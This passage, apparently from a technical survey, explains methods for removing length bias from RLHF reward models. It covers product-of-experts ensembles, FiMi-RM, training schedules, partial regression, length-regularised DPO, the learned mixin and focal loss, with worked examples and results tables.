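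The method raised accuracy on test sets designed to defeat the shortcut, from 57.7% to 68.4% on questions about images and from 61.0% to 64.4% on the word-overlap test. The low-capacity model can also learn something useful, such as that a question beginning "How many" needs a number as its answer. Clark and colleagues therefore kept that model at test time to rule out answers to which it gave almost no probability. Without this step, accuracy on the image questions was 66.1%.

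The results depended heavily on the difference in capacity. When both models had the same architecture, the kept model was often worse than one trained without debiasing. Clark and colleagues also tried training the low-capacity model first, then freezing it and training the high-capacity model with it. This always gave poor results, sometimes close to chance, probably because the low-capacity model had learned far more than the bias. A small reward model trained to good accuracy by itself could also learn far more than the bias.

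These experiments also give evidence about where to attach an output head. For animal photographs, the low-capacity model was a small branch of the main network. A branch after the first block of layers helped, one after the second helped slightly less, and one after the third did not help. With BERT, Clark and colleagues got no benefit from a branch at layer 3 or 6, so they used a bag-of-words model instead. Shinoda and colleagues found that the neurons most correlated with style features lie mainly in a reward model's early layers. An early head would therefore receive the style features, but the BERT result suggests that it could also learn much more than style.

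### FiMi-RM: a length curve fitted to the reward model

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) restricts the bias-only model's input instead of its capacity. The auxiliary network receives only a token count but can learn a curve of almost any shape. It learns this curve from the reward model's scores, so it can capture a length bias that is absent from the labels. Zhao and colleagues presented the three-stage method, FiMi-RM, at the ACL conference in July 2026.

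1. **Warm-up.** An ordinary reward model trains on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and acquires a length bias.
2. **Fitting.** The length network turns each token count into 32 numbers, much as a language model encodes a word's position. A residual network converts these into a predicted reward. Training maximises the absolute Pearson correlation between this prediction and the reward model's score, which stays fixed.
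3. **Debiasing.** The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its score and the length network's prediction. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps.

Pearson correlation measures linear association, but it can still capture a curved relation between length and reward here because it is computed with the length network's prediction, not the token count. The function of length that correlates best with the score is the average score at each length. If the score has no correlation with that function, the average score must be the same at every length. These averages change as the reward model trains, so the length network has to keep learning too.

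FiMi-RM decorrelates the reward from length rather than adding a length score to the reward. The length network's output never enters the preference probability, so the reward model is not fitted to the residual. The output is also not a log-odds value, since doubling it or reversing its sign leaves the absolute correlation unchanged. To use it in a product of experts, a developer would first have to fit its scale and sign to the labels.

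Before debiasing, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A linear penalty would therefore correct too little among short replies or too much among long ones. The location of the bend may be specific to this experiment, which used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and produced fairly short replies.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs and tested on 5,000. The chosen reply was longer in 58% of the test pairs. The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of eight replies. GPT-4 compared these picks with the starting model's replies, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4's bias toward longer replies.

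| Base model and method | Accuracy, chosen reply longer | Accuracy, rejected reply longer | Accuracy, all pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 125 |
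| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Gemma2-9B, fixed penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 158 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 168 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 123 |

FiMi-RM reduced the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma, with little change in overall accuracy. Its win rate was higher than ODIN's by 1.2 points for Qwen and 3.2 for Gemma.

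Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. For Qwen, FiMi-RM's labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and cut the average reply from 254 tokens to 174. For Gemma, the win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. They did not run PPO, which they considered too computationally demanding and too sensitive to its settings, so these results do not cover policies trained continually against the corrected score. They also question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero, since people often have good reasons to prefer detailed replies and sometimes ask for them.

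### Testing whether the model has learned only length

A developer can test a bias-only model before training the main model with it by comparing its accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the longer reply. If the longer reply wins 58% of held-out pairs, the rule is 58% accurate. A length-only model whose score always rises with length makes the same choices, so it is also 58% accurate. A model whose score falls beyond some length may do slightly better. A bias-only model with 65% accuracy is probably using something besides length, while one with 52% has not learned the length cue properly. If shorter replies win more often, the rule should pick the shorter reply instead.

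A model could also reach 58% without using length, so the developer should test it on length-matched pairs, in which both replies have the same number of tokens. A length-only model has to score these replies equally, which counts as 50% accuracy. Exact matches are rare, so the developer may have to allow a difference in length of a few per cent. Accuracy clearly above 50% then means the model has learned formatting, tone or content. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a result of 53% could easily be chance. With 2,500 pairs, it is 1 point, and 53% would be good evidence that the model uses something other than length.

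The size of the score differences on matched pairs matters too. A length-only model should give equally long replies nearly equal scores. A model that scores them one point apart at random is still right half the time, but the main model then has to learn to cancel each random difference for the ensemble to fit the data.

If a small language model fails the length-matched test, the developer can also match the pairs on bold text, lists and paragraphs. If accuracy then falls to 50%, the extra signal would have come from formatting. If accuracy stays higher, the model has learned tone or content, and the developer can add noise, reduce its size or train it for less time. A regression on style features needs this stricter matching from the start, because it can legitimately use formatting to score above 50% when only the lengths match.

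The opposite test keeps the content fixed and changes the length. Zheng and colleagues lengthened mathematical steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more verbosely, and used the results to expose length bias in process reward models. A bias-only model for data that favours long replies should score the lengthened version higher. None of these tests can detect whether the bias-only model also captures quality that correlates with length, since a word counter would pass them all and its score would still reflect that quality.

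### Calibrating the bias-only model's probabilities

Two bias-only models can make the same choices and still affect the main model differently, because the ensemble adds the bias-only model's log-odds to the main model's. If the longer reply wins 80% of pairs, a bias-only model that gives it a 90% chance and one that gives it 70% are both 80% accurate. The first leaves the main model scoring the longer reply 0.81 points too low, and the second leaves it scoring that reply 0.54 points too high.

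Overconfidence in the bias-only model can also reverse the main model's ranking. Xiong and colleagues prove that the main model departs from the best prediction for the original data exactly when the bias-only model assigns that prediction a higher probability than it has in the data. For example, if people prefer a particular long reply 85% of the time and the bias-only model gives it 90%, the main model ranks it below the shorter one. This reversal is intended if 90% is the accurate prediction from length, because the reply then wins less often than its length predicts. But if the accurate figure is only 80%, the reply is better than its length suggests, and the reversal is an error.

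To check calibration, a developer can group held-out pairs by the bias-only model's prediction. Among pairs where it gives the longer reply a 70% chance of winning, the longer reply should win about 70% of the time. Xiong and colleagues found that existing bias-only classifiers were poorly calibrated and tried two corrections before training the main model. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one fitted number. In the example above, dividing log-odds of 2.20 by 1.58 turns 90% into 80%. Dirichlet calibration, which is more flexible, fits a weighted combination of the class log-probabilities plus an offset for each class.

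The table gives their results for a product of experts. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Accuracy is for the main model on a test set where the shortcut is unreliable. Each cell lists the results with no correction, with temperature scaling and with Dirichlet calibration.

| Bias-only classifier | Calibration error | Main model's accuracy |
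|---|---|---|
| Claim without evidence, for fact-checking | 7.1 / 6.2 / 1.7 | 62.0% / 63.3% / 65.9% |
| Word-overlap features, for inference | 9.8 / 7.7 / 4.5 | 68.1% / 69.1% / 70.7% |
| Second sentence only, for inference | 3.0 / 2.4 / 0.9 | 79.4% / 79.6% / 79.4% |
| Same architecture as the main model, trained on a subset of the data | 7.4 / 3.1 / 1.5 | 69.0% / 69.9% / 70.7% |

Calibration did not help where the error was already small. The most convincing gain was in fact-checking. The word-overlap results had a standard deviation of up to 3.4 points between runs, which is larger than the gain. Calibration also lowered word-overlap accuracy from 65.5% to 62.7% for the learned mixin, in which a trainable weight already adjusts the bias-only model's influence. In image classification, Xiong and colleagues found that calibration gave inconsistent improvements.

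Dirichlet calibration may lose its advantage on preference pairs. Swapping the replies must turn a probability of p into 1 − p, so the offsets have to cancel and the weights have to be equal and opposite, which reduces the method to temperature scaling. Checking calibration separately for small and large length gaps is more useful, because a straight line can be right on average while underestimating the effect of length among short replies and overestimating it among long ones.

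A regression on a few counts needs little correction of its overall scale, because fitting chooses the scale that best matches the labels. A small language model, however, can memorise its training pairs and give the chosen replies probabilities close to 1, which would leave the main model almost nothing to learn from those pairs. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data in two, training a bias-only model on each half and using it to score the other half.

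## Training the two models in sequence or together

Even a well-calibrated bias-only model that captures nothing but length can leave the main model with an unwanted length bonus or penalty. The result also depends on when the developer fits the bias-only model and which loss trains it. For each preference pair there are two losses to choose from:

bias loss = −log σ(Δbias)

ensemble loss = −log σ(Δmain + Δbias)

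The main model trains on the ensemble loss in every version of the method.

### Which loss reaches which parameters

Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues train the models in sequence. Applied to preference pairs, their procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the bias-only model by itself, using the bias loss.
2. Freeze its weights and compute Δbias for every pair.
3. Train the main model on the ensemble loss. Δbias is now a constant, so the gradient changes only the main model's weights.
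4. Discard the bias-only model.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues update both models at every step but with separate losses, using the bias loss to train the bias-only model and the ensemble loss to train the main model. If the models share an encoder, the bias loss does not update that encoder, because doing so would teach the main model the features it should avoid. Shen and colleagues say their reward model follows this joint approach, but their equations use a single likelihood to train both networks.

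| Schedule | Bias-only model trains on | Main model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Bias loss, before the main model starts | Ensemble loss |
| Joint, separate losses | Bias loss, at every step | Ensemble loss |
| Joint, shared loss | Ensemble loss | Ensemble loss |

With separate losses, training the main model does not affect the bias-only model. The bias-only model therefore approaches the same fit as under the frozen schedule, and with enough training the main model should also approach the fit it would reach under that schedule. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues recommend joint training for its convenience and describe their results as similar to those of Clark and colleagues. In their fact-checking experiments, the bias-only model received the claim without the evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 56.49% to 66.25% on a test set balanced so that the claim alone does not help predict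 the label, and barely changed on ordinary data.

*Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests timing more directly. Its method is related to the product of experts, since it trains the main model on the errors that the biased models leave. The paper compares updating the models one after another within each batch with updating them all at once. On questions about images, with answer frequencies that differed from those in training, accuracy was 57.1% when the models were updated in turn and 57.3% when they were updated together, against 39.9% for ordinary training. The gap was wider when the biased model used the main network's own representation of the question and image. After an initial correction for answer frequencies, that version reached 56.3% with updates in turn and 52.9% with updates together. A bias-only output head on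 a reward model shares a representation in the same way, so timing may matter more there.

Han and colleagues also tried a single loss on the sum of all the outputs, which gave 35.5%, worse than ordinary training. This is weak evidence against a shared loss in a product of experts, because they added outputs already squeezed between 0 and 1 instead of log-odds.

Joint training with separate losses has a drawback at the start. An untrained bias-only model gives every reply a 50% chance of being preferred, so it doesn't stop the main model from learning to reward length. The main model has to unlearn this later. A bias-only model that just counts words takes seconds to fit, so a developer can avoid the problem by fitting it first.

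### What a shared loss leaves undecided

Suppose both models train on the ensemble loss and the bias-only model can represent any function of length. Take any such function g, add g(length) to the main model's score and subtract it from the bias-only model's score. For every pair,

(Δmain + Δg) + (Δbias − Δg) = Δmain + Δbias.

The ensemble's predictions and loss are the same as before. The data therefore determine the sum of the two scores but not how much of the length effect belongs to each model. Collecting more pairs of the same kind or checking the ensemble's accuracy on held-out pairs does not help. If the bias-only model reads the text, the same is true of anything both models can compute, including some of the signal for quality.

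The loss does not determine how the two models split the length effect, so the split depends on how they are trained. In the simplest case, each model has one weight on length, both weights start at zero, and the true length effect is 0.5. Under plain gradient descent, both weights receive the same gradient, so they grow in proportion to their learning rates. If the bias-only model's learning rate is three times the main model's, the bias-only model's weight ends at 0.375 and the main model keeps a length bonus of 0.125. Shen and colleagues describe a threefold difference as typical for their method, but the rates they list for their experiments, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, differ by a factor of only 1.6. At that ratio, the main model would keep 0.19. Large networks with modern optimisers will not follow this arithmetic closely, but the example shows that a training setting can determine how much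 bias remains in the main model.

A difference in capacity does not reliably determine what each model learns either. The mixed-capacity ensembles of Clark and colleagues combine a shared loss with a small extra loss on the low-capacity model and a refitting step that encourages independence. When they left out the refitting step, the high-capacity model's accuracy on image questions with shifted answers fell from 66.1% to 37.3%, compared with 57.7% from ordinary training. On questions with the usual answers, its accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 77.0% from ordinary training. The low-capacity model, which was supposed to learn the bias, had apparently also learned much of what was needed to answer the questions. However, the refitting step made almost no difference for sentence inference and slightly hurt accuracy on animal photographs. It also doubled training time for the photographs and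 added about 30% for the larger language models.

A penalty, such as the correlation and orthogonality terms in ODIN, can more directly determine how the score is divided between the two models. Moving a function of length from one model to the other doesn't change the ensemble loss, so even a small penalty can determine which model ends up with it. But the developer has to choose the right target, because requiring the main model's score to be uncorrelated with length is too strict if better replies also tend to be longer.

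### What freezing gets wrong when better replies are longer

The frozen schedule has no such ambiguity, because the first step fixes the bias-only model. But a length-only fit absorbs any quality that goes with length, as in the earlier example of annotators who ignore length. The calculation below, with invented numbers, gives the annotators a real preference for length as well. For each pair, let q be the difference in quality between the two replies and l the difference in length. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.4. The annotators' log-odds are

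1.0 × q + 0.5 × l.

An ordinary reward model with enough data learns this whole expression, including the unwanted bonus of 0.5 for length, whereas a perfectly debiased one would learn only q.

The bias-only model has to predict the labels from the length difference l alone. When l is higher by 1, the quality difference q is higher by 0.4 on average. Together with the annotators' own preference for length, this association would give a slope of 0.9. The fitted slope is smaller, about 0.77, because the model leaves out the part of q that l does not predict.

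The developer freezes this slope and trains the main model on the full replies. At the optimum, the main model learns the rest of the true log-odds:

q + 0.5 × l − 0.77 × l = q − 0.27 × l.

The annotators preferred longer replies, yet the main model penalises them. If two replies are equally good but one is longer by one standard deviation, the model scores the longer one 0.27 points lower. Training a policy to the exact optimum at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the shorter reply over the longer one by about 220.

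How far the frozen schedule misses depends on how closely quality and length go together.

| Correlation of quality with length | Slope of the length-only model | Length effect left in the main model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | +0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | −0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | −0.59 |

With no correlation, shrinkage is the only error, and the main model still gives a slight bonus for length. At a correlation of about 0.1, the two errors cancel. Above that, the main model penalises length more heavily as the correlation rises.

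Fitting both models together would solve the problem if the main model's input could include quality but not length. The fit would then be an ordinary logistic regression on two variables, which recovers the true coefficients of 1.0 and 0.5. The main model could not learn any function of length, so the shared loss would have a single optimum.

| Schedule | Main model receives | Bias-only model learns | Main model learns |
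|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Full reply | 0.77 × l | q − 0.27 × l |
| Frozen | Quality only | 0.77 × l | about 0.95 × q |
| Joint, shared loss | Quality only | 0.5 × l | q |
| Joint, shared loss | Full reply | b × l, for any b | q + (0.5 − b) × l |

A real reward model reads the full reply, so the last row applies to a shared loss. That row includes the desired result (b = 0.5), the ordinary reward model (b = 0) and the frozen schedule's result (b = 0.77), all of which fit the labels equally well. A penalty that removes all correlation between the main model's score and length would give b = 0.9 and leave q − 0.4 × l, which penalizes length more heavily than the result of freezing.

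### Partial regression

Statisticians know this problem from linear regression. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem gives a way to find the coefficient of one predictor while holding another constant. To find the effect of quality on an outcome y with length held constant:

1. Regress y on length and keep the residual.
2. Regress quality on length and keep that residual too.
3. Regress the residual of y on the residual of quality.

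Regressing both the outcome and quality on length, then regressing the first residual on the second, gives the same coefficient on quality as a regression that includes both predictors. This result, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, is exact for least squares but only a guide for logistic models, so this example uses a measured outcome, y = q + 0.5 × l, where q is quality and l is length. If regressing quality on length gives a slope of 0.4, the residual is q − 0.4 × l. Regressing y on length then gives a slope of 0.9 (0.5 + 0.4), and the residual, y − 0.9 × l, is also q − 0.4 × l. Because the two residuals are identical, regressing one on the other gives the correct coefficient of 1.

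A common mistake is to skip the second step and regress the residual of y on quality itself. The slope is then 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, because the first regression has already attributed some of the effect of quality to length. The frozen schedule has the same omission, since it removes what length predicts from the labels but leaves length in the main model's input. A main model that received only quality would underweight it, as in the second row of the table above. One that receives the full reply can fit the labels better, because it can compute q − 0.4 × l and give it the correct weight of 1, but its score is then the residual of quality rather than quality itself.

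That residual measures how much better a reply is than expected for its length, which could be useful for comparing existing replies. It is a poor reward, though, because the policy can raise it by cutting words without improving the reply.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that subtracting a feature's linear contribution from a reward is a form of this partial regression. They estimate the contribution by regressing the score on all the tracked features together. In the linear example, regressing on both quality and length gives length a coefficient of 0.5, and subtracting length's contribution leaves q. If length is the only tracked feature, its coefficient is 0.9 and the subtraction removes too much. They also stress that the coefficients depend on the set of replies used to estimate them. A slope estimated on preference pairs may be wrong for the replies the policy writes later, even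 if the regression included the right features.

### A length term fixed by hand

Length-regularised DPO avoids fitting the bias-only model altogether. Park and colleagues start from the usual policy objective and subtract α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in reply y:

average of [r(x, y) − α|y|] − β × KL divergence.

Here r is the reward that explains the annotators' choices, including any liking for length. The best policy π* gives each reply a probability proportional to

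π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − α|y|) / β),

where π_ref is the starting model. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

loss = −log σ(Δpolicy + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)),

where Δpolicy is the difference between the two replies in β log(π / π_ref).

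The length term has a plus sign in the loss, although the objective subtracts length. If the chosen reply is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, and the policy has less to learn from that pair. At α = 0.01, before the policy has learned to prefer either reply, a pair has a weight of 0.27 if the chosen reply is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

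α is fixed in advance, so this is a frozen schedule with the policy as the main model. Dropping the length term after training has the same effect as penalising length in the policy objective.

α need not match the length effect in the data, and the values Park and colleagues used were probably much larger than that effect. In their dialogue dataset, chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with standard deviations of about 74. A logistic model fitted to length alone would then have a slope of roughly 0.001 per token, depending on how closely the lengths within a pair agree. At 0.01, α is about ten times that slope, so it is better understood as a deliberate preference for shorter replies than as an estimate of bias.

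This fits one of their findings. On the replies in the preference data, the policy's implicit reward (β log(π / π_ref)) had little or no correlation with length, and with a large α the correlation turned negative. But on replies that the trained policies wrote themselves, which are the ones that matter for a policy, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the implicit reward, both with and without the length term.

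The length term still improved the course of training. Within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, ordinary DPO produced replies almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its win rate peaked at that point and did not improve over two full passes. With the length term at α = 0.1, length rose very little and the win rate kept improving. Its final policy won more often than ordinary DPO's, with replies almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features. They tested only 2.8-billion-parameter models.

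*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies a length penalty over repeated rounds. In each round, a reward model labels new replies from the current policy. The paper reports that without the penalty, replies can become more verbose as their quality improves.

### Choosing a schedule

For a word counter or a small regression on style, the frozen schedule is usually better. The developer can test and calibrate the bias-only model before training the main model, then reuse it across several runs. Joint training with separate losses has the same target and offers little advantage unless the bias-only model has to follow something that changes during training, as FiMi-RM's length network does.

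If the developer has a separate measure of quality, such as whether each mathematical answer is correct, they can fit the slope with a regression on both quality and length instead of length alone, then freeze only the length coefficient. In the invented example, a perfect quality measure would lower the slope from 0.77 to 0.5, and a noisy one would lower it part of the way. The developer can also collect judgements on pairs with the same content at different lengths. Quality is then nearly equal within each pair, so the fitted slope reflects the annotators' preference for length itself. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* uses an augmented dataset to train a reward model to distinguish preferences about content from requirements about length.

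Training both models on a shared loss makes sense when the developer cannot specify the bias well enough to fit it first, as in the mixed-capacity experiments. The method then needs an explicit rule for dividing the signal between the two models. The developer should also train with several random seeds and compare the main models on their own, because ensembles with identical losses can contain main models that reward length, ignore it or penalise it.

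## Letting the weight of the bias-only model vary: the learned mixin

A bias-only model that counts words makes the same prediction from a 100-word difference in length whatever the prompt. But length may predict the label well when the user asks for an essay and not at all when the question needs only a yes or no. Clark and colleagues designed the learned mixin for biases like this, which are reliable for only some examples. It keeps the product of experts but multiplies the bias-only model's contribution by a weight that the main network computes for each example.

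### The formula and its form for preference pairs

With p and b again standing for the two models' class probabilities, the ensemble is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b), where g(x) = softplus(w · h).

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer for example x, and w is a vector trained with the rest of the network. The function softplus(t) = log(1 + e^t) turns any number into a positive one. For example, −5 becomes 0.007, 0 becomes 0.69 and 5 becomes 5.007. When g = 1, the ensemble is the plain product, and as g approaches 0, the main model has to fit the example by itself.

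The weight has to be positive because a negative one would reverse the sign of the bias-only model's contribution. Suppose a longer reply gains 0.5 points from its length and the bias-only model has learned this bonus. At g = −1 the ensemble subtracts the 0.5, so the main model has to learn a length bonus of 1.0 to fit the labels, twice what it would learn in ordinary training. That bonus would remain after the developer discarded the bias-only model.

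For a preference pair, the formula becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(Δmain + g · Δbias).

Swapping the replies must turn P into 1 − P. The swap reverses the sign of both differences, so this holds only if g is the same in either order. A reward model reads the replies separately and has a hidden layer for each, so the developer must decide how to combine the two when computing g. If g depends on the order, it can leak the label, because training code usually puts the chosen reply first. For example, a g computed from the first reply's hidden layer minus the second's could learn to be large when the first reply is longer and zero when it is shorter, so that the ensemble uses length only where length gives the right answer.

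Adding the two hidden layers avoids the leak, and so does computing g from the prompt alone. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) does the latter for a length score that stays in the final reward.

### Over-compensation in the plain product

Clark and colleagues built a synthetic test from MNLI, a three-label inference dataset. In 80% of the training examples, they put a token at the start of the second sentence that matched the label nine times out of ten, and a "0" at the end. In the other 20%, the first token was random and the sentence ended in "1". The bias-only model received only the first token, so its input did not indicate whether that token was random.

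In the examples ending in "1", an unbiased model would give the label indicated by the first token a probability of 33% on average. The main model trained with the plain product gave it 22.5%, so it had learned to treat the token as evidence against that label.

This happens because the first token matches the label about 79% of the time over the whole training set, so the bias-only model favours the indicated label over each of the others by about 7.4 to 1. When the sentence ends in "1", the true odds are even. To let the ensemble fit those examples, the main model has to cancel the 7.4-to-1 preference. With no other information, it would have to give the indicated label a probability of only 6%. The two sentences do carry other information, which is presumably why the measured effect was milder.

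The figure was 34.5% with the learned mixin. The weight g averaged 0.00 on examples ending in "1" and 1.91 on the rest, so the network had learned to switch off the bias-only model on examples ending in "1". Accuracy on test data with a random first token was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with the plain product of experts and 75.8% with the learned mixin. A model trained with random first tokens from the start reached 78.9%.

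The same thing can happen with length. Suppose the longer reply wins 70% of pairs for open-ended questions and 50% for arithmetic, with equal numbers of each and the same length gap throughout. A bias-only model that counts words learns the average win rate of 60%, or log-odds of 0.41. The plain product then leaves the main model with a length penalty of 0.41 on arithmetic and a length bonus of 0.44 on open-ended questions. Weighting the bias-only model by 0 for arithmetic and about 2.1 for open-ended questions would remove both.

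On real data, too, g tended to be larger where the bias was more reliable. In a test on questions about images, the bias-only model received only the type of question, and Clark and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between g and the bias-only model's expected accuracy. For questions beginning "Is this a", the bias-only model's usual answer was "no". The value of g was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where "no" was correct, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" could not be correct.

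The weight measures only how well the shortcut predicts the label, so it can also be high for prompts where users really do want a long reply.

### When the weight collapses to zero

Freezing the bias-only model normally settles how the two models divide the length effect. A trainable g reopens the question. In the earlier invented example, the annotators' log-odds were q + 0.5 × l, for quality q and length l, and the frozen length-only model had a slope of 0.77. With a constant weight g, the main model's best fit is

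q + (0.5 − 0.77g) × l.

As with a shared loss, the ensemble fits the labels equally well however the bias is split between the main model and the bias-only model. The bias-only model's weight, g, can therefore fall to 0, in which case the main model has learned all of the bias.

Clark and colleagues observed this collapse in practice and added an entropy penalty to the loss:

R = λ · H(softmax(g(x) log b)), where H(z) = −Σ z log z.

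They write w for the penalty's strength, λ. Entropy is highest when the weighted bias-only prediction is uniform, which happens at g = 0. For a preference pair in which the bias-only model gives one reply a probability of 80%, H is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.50 at g = 1 and 0.22 at g = 2. The penalty therefore adds the most to the loss when the bias-only model is ignored.

The table covers four of their tests, and the shortcut misleads in all of them. Scores are accuracy for the image and word-overlap tests, F1 for the passages with distractors, and exact match for the location questions.

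| Test | Ordinary training | Plain product | Learned mixin | Learned mixin with penalty | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions with shifted answers | 39.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 0.36 |
| Passages with a distractor sentence | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| Questions about locations, absent from training | 41.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 | 0.4 |
| Word-overlap inference, BERT | 62.4 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 0.03 |

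On the second and third tests, the unpenalised mixin did no better than ordinary training. Its average weight was 0.13 on the distractor passages and 0.25 on the location questions, and the penalty raised these to 5.16 and 5.01. On the synthetic data the weight did not collapse and the penalty made almost no difference.

The gains in the penalised column should be viewed very cautiously because Clark and colleagues, as they openly acknowledge, chose the penalty's strength on the test sets themselves. Their training data contained no examples of the shift they were testing for, and none of their datasets came with a development set that had a similar shift. The best strength ranged from 0.005 on some synthetic data to 2.0 on the distractor passages, a factor of 400, so a developer could not just reuse a value from another task.

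The penalty also keeps falling as g grows, so it gives training no reason to stop at a correct value of g. A flexible main model can offset any excess by learning a bias in the opposite direction. In the invented example, g = 2 would leave the main model with a length penalty of 1.04, about twice the size of the bonus that the developer wanted to remove. An opposite bias may improve scores on some of the test sets. In the image data, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing, so a model that avoids "tennis" has an advantage. But a policy trained on a reward model with an opposite length bias would just write replies that are too short.

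### A weaker result on toxic-language labels

Toxicity labels are closer to preference data than answers to inference and image questions are. Those questions mostly have one right answer, while toxicity is more a matter of judgement and annotators agree on it less often. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied the learned mixin to about 86,000 tweets. One of their bias-only models counted swear words that do not refer to any social group. The main model was RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, and they discarded the bias-only model after training.

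The classifier wrongly flagged 43.7% of harmless tweets containing such swear words, down from 64.7%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored accuracy to 94.2%, so the drop came from removing that model, not simply from poor training of the main model. Some of that accuracy may not be worth having, since the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same biases. The debiased model also wrongly flagged more harmless tweets that mention a minority group in neutral terms (14.0%, up from 10.2%).

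The learned mixin did little to reduce dialect bias. Classifiers wrongly flag many tweets in African American English, so Zhou and colleagues trained a second bias-only model on each tweet's estimated dialect. The false-positive rate for tweets in that dialect fell from 16.8% to 16.1%.

Changing the labels worked better. They had GPT-3 translate toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans, and changed the label to non-toxic when a classifier rated the translation non-toxic. This changed 954 labels and lowered the rate to 12.7%. They warn against using the translation step in a real system, and used it only to show that the labels were a large part of the problem.

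They attribute the bias in inference datasets to how crowd workers wrote the sentences, and the bias in toxicity labels to how people judge one another's speech. Length bias in preference data also comes partly from how people judge what they read. If annotators choose padded replies because they mistake length for effort, the closest equivalent to relabelling is to have them compare those replies with shortened versions.

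### Weighting pairs instead of adding scores

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested a simpler use of the bias-only model, called debiased focal loss. The main model makes its prediction alone, and the bias-only model determines only how much each example counts:

loss = −(1 − b)^γ × log p,

where b and p are now the probabilities that the bias-only and main models give to the correct label. For a preference pair, b is σ(Δbias) and p is σ(Δmain). Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training. With γ = 2, their default, a pair has a weight of 0.04 if the bias-only model gave the chosen reply 80%, and 0.64 if it gave that reply 20%.

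On preference pairs, γ = 2 is probably too high. Suppose the longer reply wins 80 of 100 pairs and the bias-only model correctly gives it an 80% chance of winning. The 80 pairs it wins have a total weight of 80 × 0.04 = 3.2, and the 20 it loses have a total weight of 20 × 0.64 = 12.8. The weighted data therefore favour the shorter reply by 4 to 1, so the main model learns to prefer shorter replies. With γ = 1, both totals are 16 and the preference disappears.

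In general, if people prefer the longer reply with probability P, the main model's optimum is

Δmain = log(P / (1 − P)) − γ · Δbias.

At γ = 1, this is exactly the optimum of the product of experts. Raising γ to 2 has the same effect as fixing g at 2 in the learned mixin.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared the two methods on inference and fact-checking. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary test data, then accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. InferSent is an older and weaker model than BERT.

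| Bias and main model | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim without evidence, BERT | 86.0 / 56.5 | 86.5 / 66.3 | 83.1 / 64.0 |
| Second sentence only, BERT | 90.5 / 80.5 | 90.1 / 82.2 | 89.6 / 83.0 |
| Second sentence only, InferSent | 84.2 / 68.9 | 80.4 / 73.7 | 73.5 / 73.1 |
| Word overlap, BERT | 84.5 / 61.9 | 84.2 / 66.3 | 84.0 / 69.3 |

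Neither method is better on every measure. Focal loss lowered accuracy on ordinary data more than the other method did in every row, and with InferSent the drop was almost 11 points. Its good results on the second-sentence bias come from a test set of examples that a second-sentence classifier gets wrong, where leaning against the cue improves the score. On word overlap, focal loss beat the learned mixin, which had scored 64.0% without the entropy penalty and 66.2% with it. Plain weighting with γ = 1, which Clark and colleagues had used as a baseline, reached 69.2% on the same test.

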